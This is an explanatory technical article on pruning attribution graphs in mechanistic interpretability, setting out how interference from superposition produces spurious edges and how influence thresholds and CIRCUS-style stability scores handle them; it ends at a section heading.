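# Telling functional connections from interference when pruning attribution graphs

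## Why almost every pair of features appears connected

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output by studying the numbers inside it. One of its main methods for language models is circuit tracing. The researcher chooses a prompt and a word that the model predicts next, then breaks the model's internal activity into units that each stand for something recognisable, such as "this text is inside an acronym" or "this number ends in 6". The researcher then draws an arrow from each unit to every later unit it contributed to, which gives an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph by scoring the units and arrows and removing those that score below a cut-off.

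Pruning is difficult because many arrows in an attribution graph don't represent connections the model uses. A language model represents far more features than its internal space can keep separate, and features that share space affect one another whether or not the effect is useful. Researchers call this side effect "interference". It appears on the graph as an arrow with a number, just as a functional connection does, and the number can be large.

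### The residual stream and its features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the starting value plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This running total is usually called the residual stream, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, which is high when the model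 gives little probability to the actual next token.

Features are hypothesized to be directions in this space, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the network's state as the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Features are also sparse, meaning that each one is inactive on most inputs.

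The MLP's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tracing circuits usually train a substitute for the layer, called a transcoder. A transcoder feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero (the ReLU). The feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by this activation, to the transcoder's output. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, with a penalty on total activation that keeps most features at zero on any given token.

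*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Its activation function is a JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the input passes a threshold. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. When the largest 18-layer CLT replaced the MLPs, the network's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, the method therefore adds the difference between the MLPs' outputs and the CLT's reconstruction back as fixed "error nodes", so that the graph's numbers match the real model's.

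### How two vectors make a weight

Because the residual stream is a sum, the effect of one feature on a later one takes only a line of algebra. Let the source feature have activation *a* and decoder vector **d**, and let the target feature, some layers later, have encoder vector **e**. The source adds *a***d** to the stream. The target takes the dot product of **e** with the whole stream, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The source's share of the target's input is therefore

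*a* × (**d** · **e**).

The activation *a* changes from prompt to prompt, but **d** · **e** depends only on the two trained vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. This dot product is the virtual weight between the two features. For a CLT, **d** is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for its own layer and each later layer before the target's.

Dunefsky and colleagues give this clean split as their main reason for using transcoders. If a real MLP stands between two features, the effect of one on the other passes through the MLP's nonlinear response, which varies with the input, so no fixed number describes the effect.

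Through attention, a feature at one token can also affect a feature at a later token. An attention head computes how much each token should take from each earlier token, a pattern that depends nonlinearly on the text, and applies a fixed matrix to whatever it carries across. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these patterns, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors, at their values on the prompt. Each head then acts as one more matrix along the route from **d** to **e**. The total connecting weight on that prompt is the sum over all such routes, including the direct one, and the attribution edge is the source's activation times this weight. A source with activation 4 and a connecting weight of 0.2 contributes an edge of 0.8, while an inactive source contributes nothing. All the edges that arrive at a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

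Freezing attention patterns means the graph shows what information the attention heads carried but not why they attended where they did. The graph therefore explains little on prompts where the model's behavior depends mainly on which token the heads attend to.

### More features than dimensions

The virtual weight between two features is zero only if **d** and **e** are exactly perpendicular. A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than *m* features, some must overlap, a condition that Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In their account, the directions are almost perpendicular, so activating one feature affects the rest of the network as if many others were slightly active. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because few of them are active together.

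How much overlap is unavoidable? Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a standard lower bound. Among *n* unit vectors in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap (dot product, ignoring sign) is at least

√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))),

which comes to about 1/√*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. They also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with squared overlaps close to the 1/*m* that the geometry predicts.

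Some researchers question the premise as it applies to neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known neurons that appear to have several functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the argument needs little theory in the narrower residual stream, where a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens has to pass through a few thousand dimensions at most, and a CLT adds millions of features. For features on that scale, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that "they will all be connected".

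The mechanism appears even with three features in two dimensions, represented as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues give this as the best arrangement when the features are equally important and equally rare. Each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. Suppose a small network tries to reproduce three activations by compressing them into the plane, reading them back along the same three directions, and applying a ReLU. Ideally, the weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and the weight between different features would be 0, but in the plane the weight between different features is −0.5.

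| Activations in | After reading back | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative values at the other two outputs, and the output is perfect. When two are equally active, each cancels half of the other. A weak feature next to a strong one disappears, and three equally active features cancel completely. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, so the network can represent three features in two dimensions and rarely make these errors.

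*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the table of overlaps in such a network as its virtual weights. The plane then contains six connections between different features, all strong and none useful. Deleting one from the table would leave the outputs for single-feature inputs unchanged and improve the outputs for some other inputs. But the network itself can't have the edited table, because no three unit vectors in a plane have those overlaps.

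The second example uses 4,096 random unit vectors in 256 dimensions, which is closer to the size of a working model. The overlap between two of them averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625, so a typical pair overlaps by about 0.06. Arranging the vectors carefully would reduce this only slightly, because the lower bound above also applies to the root-mean-square overlap and equals 0.0605 here. Training can therefore change which pairs overlap but can barely reduce the total overlap.

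Among any one direction's overlaps with the other 4,095, the largest will be about 0.23, nearly four times the typical value, simply because there are thousands of them. If the same feature also has a functional connection of 0.15 learned in training, some 65 accidental overlaps would rank above it. Small overlaps also matter because they can add up. Sixteen features active together at strength 1, each with a typical accidental overlap, shift the target's input by around 0.25 in one direction or the other, as much as the largest single accidental overlap.

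Real encoder and decoder vectors aren't random and vary in length, so these figures give only a rough scale. But the pattern does appear in practice. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and fitted it with a transcoder of 4,096 features. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

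### Connections that leak from other connections

Overlap between features also causes what Olah named weight superposition in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Suppose training has built one functional connection, from feature A in one layer to feature B in the next, with strength 1. The network stores this as a matrix that turns A's direction into B's. Let C be another feature in A's layer and D another in B's. When C is active, the matrix turns the part of C that lies along A into activity along B, and D picks up that activity to the extent that it overlaps with B. The apparent weight from C to D is therefore the overlap of C with A times the overlap of D with B.

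With the overlaps from the triangle, this comes to −0.5 × −0.5, or +0.25. A list of weights will show C exciting D, although nothing in the training data links the two. Each intended connection leaks in this way into every pair whose directions overlap with its own, so the weight a researcher reads off for C and D is their intended weight, if they have one, plus the leakage from all the other connections. Olah added, as preliminary thinking, that leakage between weights can apparently add up in a helpful direction. If so, knowing whether a connection was intended isn't enough to tell whether it is useful, and the practical test is how the loss changes when the connection is removed.

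### What a non-zero weight can mean

Some pairs of features are never active together on real text. For example, a feature for Polish surnames might have a large positive virtual weight to a feature for line breaks in Java code, but whenever a surname appears, the line-break feature is so far below its threshold that the extra input doesn't activate it. Attribution graphs exclude such pairs automatically because they contain only active features. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs.

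Negative weights need more care because the connection itself keeps two features from coactivating if one reliably switches the other off. Ameisen and colleagues found such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features that represent "can't answer". A filter based on coactivation would remove that connection, and an ordinary attribution graph would not show it because the suppressed feature is inactive.

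Other pairs do coactivate, and their connection has a real effect that doesn't help the model. The −0.5 weights in the plane have such an effect whenever two features are active. The weight from "IN" to "utions" does too, because each occurrence of "IN" moves at least a little probability to a continuation that is always wrong. These connections remain in the step from virtual weights to attribution graphs, because the source and target are both active and the product of activation and weight is not zero, so an edge appears.

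Other connections are functional, meaning that removing them raises the model's average loss. A likely example is the path that Ameisen and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The path runs from features for the final digits 6 and 9, through a feature for that combination, to features for sums that end in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 also suppressed the later steps on the path, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Because the experiment suppressed whole groups of features, it is stronger evidence for the path than for any single weight on it.

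The formula for an edge multiplies an activation by a weight whether the connection is functional or a useless one between coactive features, so an edge of 0.8 could be either. Twenty tokens with a hundred active features each make 2,000 nodes. About a million pairs of these nodes can have an edge, because one node is in an earlier layer than the other and no later in the text.

In principle, researchers could use the loss to decide every case by removing each connection in turn, running the model over a large body of text, and checking whether its predictions get worse. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, so researchers rely on scores that need less compute. They have some reason to hope that these scores work, because training puts strong pressure on the model to correct connections that do serious damage, and very little to correct those that do minor damage. The accidental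 overlaps of 0.23, and a token whose strongest connection leads to a word ending it never precedes, are evidence against this. Any rule for pruning an attribution graph therefore depends on whether its score can distinguish functional connections from those that link coactivating features and affect the model but don't improve its predictions.

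## Keeping the edges that carry most influence on one prompt

The simplest score for an edge is the absolute value of its attribution. The researcher picks a small number ε and discards every edge that scores below it. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, state this rule for their graphs of Gemma-3-4B, an open model that takes images as well as text. They give no value for ε, and the experimental settings they report belong to a more elaborate rule that Anthropic published in 2025.

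A good value for ε is hard to find because edges have no common scale. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced features in image generators and discarded every contribution below 0.001 before any other pruning. Each of their graphs accounts for the input to one chosen feature, so they could add up the surviving contributions and measure how much was missing. In FLUX.1[schnell], the median shortfall for image features was 3.1, against a median input of about 50. In FLUX.1[dev], the median shortfall was similar, about 2.6, but the median input was only 12. The same ε therefore removed a median of 6.5% of the input in FLUX.1[schnell] and 20% in FLUX.1[dev]. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes each pair of layers separately to avoid mixing their scales. It also offers the option of keeping a set share of each pair's total instead of using a fixed ε.

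Pruning with a fixed ε also doesn't depend on where an edge leads. It keeps an edge of weight 5 even if the target has no effect on the output, and may remove an edge of weight 0.05 even if it lies on the only route to the answer.

### Scoring by every path to the output

Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output, then score each edge by the influence of the node it points to. The calculation is short enough to do by hand on a small graph.

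Suppose an output node receives +3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. X receives +2 from feature U and +2 from feature V, and Y receives +1 from U. The algorithm takes absolute values, so −1 counts as 1, and then divides each node's inputs by their total. X supplies 0.75 of the output node's input and Y supplies 0.25. U and V each supply half of X's input, and U supplies all of Y's.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. U reaches the output through X with strength 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and through Y with strength 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so its influence is 0.625. V has an influence of 0.375, X of 0.75 and Y of 0.25. For a graph with thousands of nodes, the algorithm puts the shares into a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of *A*² then give the combined strength of all two-step paths, those of *A*³ the strength of all three-step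 paths, and so on. The sum over every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forward through the model, and a single matrix inversion gives the whole sum.

Real graphs usually have several output nodes, one for each likely next token. Yang and colleagues, for instance, include up to ten and aim to cover 95% of the probability. A node's overall influence is its average influence on these tokens, weighted toward the more probable ones.

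The algorithm then prunes first nodes, then edges. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down as long as their running total doesn't exceed 80% of the sum. In the small graph the sum is 2. X and U make up 69% of it, and adding V would bring the total to 88%, so the algorithm removes V and Y. It then recalculates the shares and influences for the remaining nodes, and scores each edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until their running total reaches 98%, this time including the edge that reaches the threshold.

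Ameisen and colleagues say that these percentages correspond only "very roughly" to how much influence on the output survives pruning. One reason is that each path counts once for every node on it, so the influences in the small graph add up to 2 although there is only one output to explain. Taking absolute values also makes the score harder to interpret. U raises the output through X and lowers it through Y, and both routes add to its influence, so a source whose routes cancel exactly could still rank near the top. But absolute values do let features that suppress a rival answer count as influential. Those features would disappear under a variant that Ameisen and colleagues mention in passing, which sets negative weights to zero.

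The default cuts typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to read.

Later researchers have changed the settings to suit their own graphs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features, then keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. Mazur and colleagues keep 80% and 98%, but prune image features and text features separately because a single ranking could remove entire layers of either type. An edge can be kept under one setting and cut under another, and *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by the share of settings that keep it.

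### How much a smaller graph still accounts for

Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect of pruning with two scores. Both treat input from error nodes as unexplained, and after pruning they count deleted nodes as errors too. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back through features to the prompt's tokens. In a chain of three links where each node gets 90% of its input from the node before and 10% from errors, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

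Long chains therefore lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a graph built with a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Researchers still use both scores to compare transcoders. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare several ways of training CLTs.

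Ameisen and colleagues used four settings of the node threshold to prune the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the setting from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Removing the next 82 nodes lowers it by another 0.13, and removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. If interference were a long tail of weak edges beneath a group of strong functional ones, completeness should hold steady as pruning removes the tail, then drop sharply. Here the loss per node keeps rising. Four settings on one prompt could miss a sharp drop, but they give no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.9.

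Completeness can't identify interference, because it counts an accidental edge from an active feature as explained input, just as it does a functional edge. Deleting a feature that contributes only interference therefore lowers the score.

### What gets in and what never appears

Prompt graphs exclude interference between features that never fire together, as Olah and colleagues intended, but pruning by influence can favour the interference that remains. Suppose two sources with activation 4 feed the same feature, one through an accidental overlap of 0.23 and the other through a functional connection of 0.15. Their edges are 0.92 and 0.6. The accidental edge has the larger share of the target's input, so pruning removes the functional edge first. The source with the accidental edge also passes more influence back to everything that feeds it.

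Including only likely tokens as outputs removes some interference. For example, the push from "IN" towards "utions" would probably not appear in a graph, because "utions" is unlikely to be among the top predictions. Interference with an intermediate feature or a likely token remains, and the size of its effect isn't enough to tell whether it helps. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson therefore score a weight's effect on the outputs separately from its effect on the loss.

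Features that determine the answer can also have low influence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran the algorithm on open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an" rather than "a", and its graph contains features for "accountant", which it has not yet written. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, yet they carried only a modest share of the influence. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest comes from features that detect the need for an article and raise the scores of both "a" and "an". These features count as influential because they raise the score of "an", even though they don't favour it over "a". A strict threshold could therefore keep them and remove the features that determine which article the model predicts.

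Some causes are missing from the graph before pruning begins. For example, the suppressed "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are inactive, so they have no node. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active on at least one of the two. This works only if the researcher already has an idea of which contrast to try. Mazur and colleagues trace a feature's input before the activation function, so they can also graph an inactive feature, but they have to choose the feature first.

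Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it has a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that name. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. Here, the contributions came partly from features at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed those features from the attention calculation in 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Their method uses residual stream features instead of transcoder features, so edges that pass through an MLP are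 no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### What ablation can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts to test how well a feature's influence predicts the effect of ablating it. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. Activation is a poor predictor because two features can both be active while only one of them affects the output, according to another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

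For pairs of features, they also compared the first feature's influence on the second with the change in the second when they ablated the first. The average Spearman rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. Few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or low influence but a large effect.

Direct edges are almost guaranteed to show this agreement because the researchers freeze attention patterns during the test and hold MLP outputs at preset values over a few layers. Ablating the source therefore changes the target's input by the value of the edge. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct edges as "nearly forced" to pass, and certain to pass if the intervention ends at the target's layer. An accidental overlap passes as easily as a functional connection because its effect on the target is equally real.

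The test is more informative about longer claims, such as feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising a token's score. Inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, but whether C and the token follow depends on how the model responds. Even here, the setup favors finding an effect. The researchers usually alter a whole group of related features and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They often have to push features to a negative multiple of their original activation before the output changes much. In another acronym prompt, reversing the only feature in a group labelled "say _A" had a minor effect on the answer, though a clearer effect appeared at five times that strength.

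Agreement between the graph and the model also weakens over successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the 18-layer model and in the substitute network they use to draw its graphs, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded in later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. An influence score adds up paths of many steps, so it relies most heavily on the graph's long-range predictions, which are the least accurate.

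The substitute model may sometimes use a different mechanism from the real model. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another over several layers, while the CLT graph collapses the Copenhagen chain into features in layer 1. If the real model builds up the answer gradually, the CLT graph assigns part of the computation to the wrong layer, and no pruning threshold can correct that.

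Mazur and colleagues ran a similar ablation test on FLUX.1[schnell] and found mean rank correlations of 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Predicted influence agreed well with actual effects for the strongest pairs. Among weak and moderate pairs, the actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more at the same predicted influence, even though every feature tested was among the 30 most influential in its graph. A pruning threshold usually falls among these weaker edges, where the ranking is least reliable.

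Mazur and colleagues' best evidence that the graphs capture more than coactivation comes from a test of colour. When asked for a white stop sign, the generator often paints a red one. Suppressing its "red" feature helps, and suppressing three related features as well helps more. The researchers chose these three either from the attribution graph or by how strongly they coactivated with "red" across 48 prompts. Over eight prompts with 30 images each, suppressing the features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for the coactivating features, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. On FLUX.1[dev], with a vision-language model as judge, the features chosen from the graph did better on both measures, with 81.9% against 62.7% for colour and 7.2% against 31.3%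 for ruined objects. Because people picked the three features from the graph, the result supports using the graph to guide a researcher more than it supports the automatic pruning.

### When the small contributions decide

After each cut, a feature's edges no longer add up exactly to its input. Mazur and colleagues measured this error in 86 graphs from FLUX.1[schnell]. After the fixed cut-off at 0.001, the mean error was 7.9% for image features and 5.1% for text features. The 80% and 98% cuts then removed roughly nine-tenths of the remaining edges and raised the mean error to 12.4% for image features and 9.1% for text features.

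The error after pruning can be small for reasons that have little to do with a good choice of edges. Mazur and colleagues exempt error nodes from pruning, and these supply about 30% of the input to image features. Identifiable features supply only 46%, compared with 84% for text features. The deleted contributions can also be positive or negative, so they can cancel. In some graphs pruning even reduced the error, because the deleted edges happened to balance what the fixed cut-off had already removed.

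Merging can also hide cancellation. Before pruning, Mazur and colleagues combine all the places where a feature is active into one node. If the feature raises the target in one part of the image and lowers it in another, its edge is small. They saw no sign that this was a serious problem in their own cases.

Cancellation can make a pruned graph misleading when a feature is near its threshold. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 4. It receives +6 from one source, −3 from another and +0.1 from each of twenty more, so its input is 5 and it fires. The absolute contributions add up to 11, and the two largest make up 9 of that, or 82%. Keeping the largest contributions until they reach 80% therefore leaves only +6 and −3, which add up to 3. This is below the threshold, so the pruned graph can't explain why the feature fired, even though it shows the largest positive and negative contributions.

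The result depends on the details of the rule. If the algorithm stops before the contribution that crosses the threshold, as the node cut does, only +6 survives. The feature then appears to fire at 6, and the graph omits the source that was inhibiting it. A 98% cut would keep at least eighteen of the small contributions, and everything kept would sum to at least 4.8, but only if the sources of those small contributions had already survived the 80% cut on nodes.

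We would also prune the twenty small sources if we tested them one at a time. Removing any one of them leaves the input at 4.9, and the feature still fires, but removing all twenty would switch it off.

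## Repeating the pruning under many thresholds

If the default thresholds are arbitrary, a researcher can prune with several and see which edges survive each time. *CIRCUS*, a method that Swapnil Parekh released in March 2026, does this for attribution graphs. It computes one graph for a prompt, prunes it separately under *B* pairs of thresholds (one for nodes, one for edges), and gives each edge *e* a stability score:

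*s*(*e*) = (number of settings that keep *e*) / *B*.

With three settings, an edge that survives one, two or all three of them scores 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The edges that score 1 form the consensus circuit, and the edges that survive at least one setting form the union. Building the graph takes most of the compute and happens only once, so the extra prunings add very little.

CIRCUS then sorts the edges into classes. Core edges score 1. Contingent edges survive only some settings but have a lot of influence. Noise edges have a low score and little influence. A low score doesn't establish that an edge is noise, because the score measures how consistently the edge survives when the analyst changes a threshold, and an edge that is often pruned can still contribute to the model's computation.

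### When one setting contains another

Suppose three settings keep the top 10, the top 30 and the top 100 edges of the same ranking. Each graph contains all the smaller ones, so the top 10 edges get a stability score of 1, the next 20 get 2/3 and the remaining 70 get 1/3. Repeating the pruning adds no information here, because the consensus is just the graph from the strictest setting and the stability score is the original ranking rounded to three levels.

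To avoid this, one setting has to be strict on nodes and lenient on edges, and another lenient on nodes and strict on edges. At a node threshold of 0.7 and an edge threshold of 0.99, the two-step algorithm deletes every edge that touches a minor node but keeps weak edges between major nodes. At 0.9 and 0.95, it keeps more of the minor nodes and their stronger edges but deletes weak edges between major nodes, so neither graph contains the other. The algorithm also recalculates every share after it removes nodes, so an edge's rank can change from one setting to the next. Even then, an edge has to be fairly strong and join two major nodes to survive both settings, so the consensus will look much like a single pruning at 0.7 and 0.95.

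In the run that CIRCUS reports in most detail, the three graphs appear to be nested. The union has 25,478 edges and the consensus has 625. Leaving out the strictest setting (0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges) raises the consensus to 6,917 edges, while leaving out either of the others doesn't change it. If nested, the graphs would have 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, and their pairwise overlaps (shared edges divided by all edges in either graph) would be 0.025, 0.09 and 0.27, averaging 0.13. The reported overlaps have the same range and average. So on this prompt the consensus is the graph the strictest setting produces by itself, and it is 40 times smaller than the union because the analyst chose settings that far apart.

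The consensus also depends on which settings are included. On the same graph, three slightly different settings gave a consensus of 887 edges, and a grid of 25 settings gave one of 180. When the consensus keeps only edges that survive every setting, adding a setting can remove edges but never add them. Repeating the pruning therefore still requires choosing a set of thresholds in place of a single one.

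### What the consensus retains

The experiments used 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models. Most prompts were short factual completions such as "The capital of France is". The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union and retained about 0.81 of the edge weight on Gemma. Pairs of pruned graphs overlapped by about 0.33, which does not necessarily mean the settings disagreed, because a graph of 100 edges inside a graph of 300 has the same overlap. The later conference version of *CIRCUS* reports a consensus 28 times smaller than the union that retains 86% of the influence, and repeats the result on 50 reasoning tasks in arithmetic, common sense and science.

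At equal size, the consensus did somewhat better than a plain ranking. In the detailed run, its 625 edges retained 0.78 of the influence, compared with 0.73 for the 625 edges with the highest individual influence. But if the graphs were nested, agreement between settings can't explain the difference. It more likely arises because strict two-step pruning removes minor nodes first and so keeps edges on paths between the nodes that remain.

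CIRCUS also reports a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the shares of influence before and after pruning, whereas researchers who test circuits usually compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the circuit running alone. A small value would mean that the consensus spreads influence much as the full graph does, but would not show whether it predicts the same words. The March paper leaves running the consensus alone, with all other edges masked, to future work.

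The evidence from the real model comes from activation patching on 20 prompts. The procedure sets the residual stream to zero at randomly chosen combinations of layer and token, which damages the prediction. It then restores the original values at a limited number of places and measures how far the correct token's logit recovers. Restoring places from the consensus recovered 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random places and 1.6 for a matched control set. The consensus places recovered more than the random places on 18 of the 20 prompts.

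Other versions of the test separated the groups less clearly. When the damage consisted of activations from another prompt instead of zeros, the three recoveries were 7.3, 3.5 and 0.4, and the consensus beat the random places on only 12 prompts. Deleting places instead of restoring them changed the logit by 22.2 for the consensus and by 20.1 for random places. The patching result is still good evidence that the consensus finds places in the model that matter. But restoring the residual stream at one place restores everything stored there, so the test can't show which edges into that place mattered.

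### Unstable edges that do useful work

Parekh, in *The Parliament in the Model*, a blog post about the method, describes the discarded edges as "mostly noise". The same post also says that edges with low stability mark redundant or context-dependent parts of the computation, which is a different claim. The detailed run fits the second description better:

| Class | Edges | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
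| Core | 625 | 47.2% |
| Contingent | 6,214 | 45.2% |
| Noise | 0 | 0% |
| In no class | 18,639 | 7.6% |

No edge met the definition of noise. Together, the contingent edges carried almost as much influence as the core edges, although the average core edge carried about ten times as much as the average contingent edge. The consensus leaves out more than half of the influence in the union.

Stability also only weakly predicts the effect of deleting an edge. CIRCUS deleted edges one at a time and recalculated the graph's total influence. The drop was about 18 times larger on average for edges that survived all three settings than for those that survived two, but the rank correlation between stability and the drop was only 0.29. Stability has just three possible scores, so hundreds of edges tie, which lowers the correlation. But the test is generous, because both quantities come from the same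 graph and it doesn't involve the model itself. The 0.29 therefore isn't directly comparable with the 0.72 of Ameisen and colleagues, who ablated features in the real model.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether unstable edges are useless. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the word that came next the first time. The edges connect attention heads and MLP layers instead of features. An automated method removes an edge if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. The researchers ran it three times per model on each of five word sets (rare words, common words, two frequency bands in between, and a mixture), which gave 75 circuits.

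They then kept only the edges that appeared in all five conditions, the equivalent of a strict consensus. These edges recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Relaxing the rule to edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models, which shows that the strict rule had removed most of a working circuit.

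Some edges appeared in only one condition, and about nine in ten of these appeared in only one of the three runs. They had no effect by themselves. But when the researchers added the edges unique to one condition to the strict core of the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. The gain was still 73 points on the conditions where the method had not selected those edges. Makou and colleagues infer that the model has many interchangeable routes and that the pruning happens to pick different ones each time. Once the majority edges were in place, adding the unstable ones made almost no difference.

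In the same experiment, a lenient test made the largest model's incomplete core look almost faithful. The model's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing edge of each component in the strict core, instead of only the selected edges. The patching test in CIRCUS is similarly lenient because it restores whole places in the residual stream.

Statisticians know this problem from stability selection, which repeats a selection method on many random halves of a dataset and keeps the variables it chooses often enough. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) show that useful variables that can substitute for one another "split the vote". If ten variables are nearly interchangeable, the method tends to choose one each time, so it chooses each in about a tenth of the runs. In their simulation, the method chose each of ten close stand-ins for a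 strong hidden cause less often than it chose many variables with weaker effects. To fix this, they group the substitutes and count how often the method selects at least one member of the group.

Because CIRCUS doesn't resample anything, features that can substitute for one another split the influence and fall below the threshold together, instead of being selected in different runs. Suppose a feature gets 40% of its input from one source and 10% from each of six similar sources. A strict setting can keep the one and drop the six, although the six together supply 60%. This is probably common, because Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in a single graph. They group such features by hand and call the process somewhat subjective, so voting by group would bring back some of the analyst's judgment that CIRCUS is meant to remove.

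Testing the dropped features one by one in the model wouldn't settle the question either. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most transcoder features in the same two models have no effect when ablated individually; on average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama do.

### Accidental edges that survive every setting

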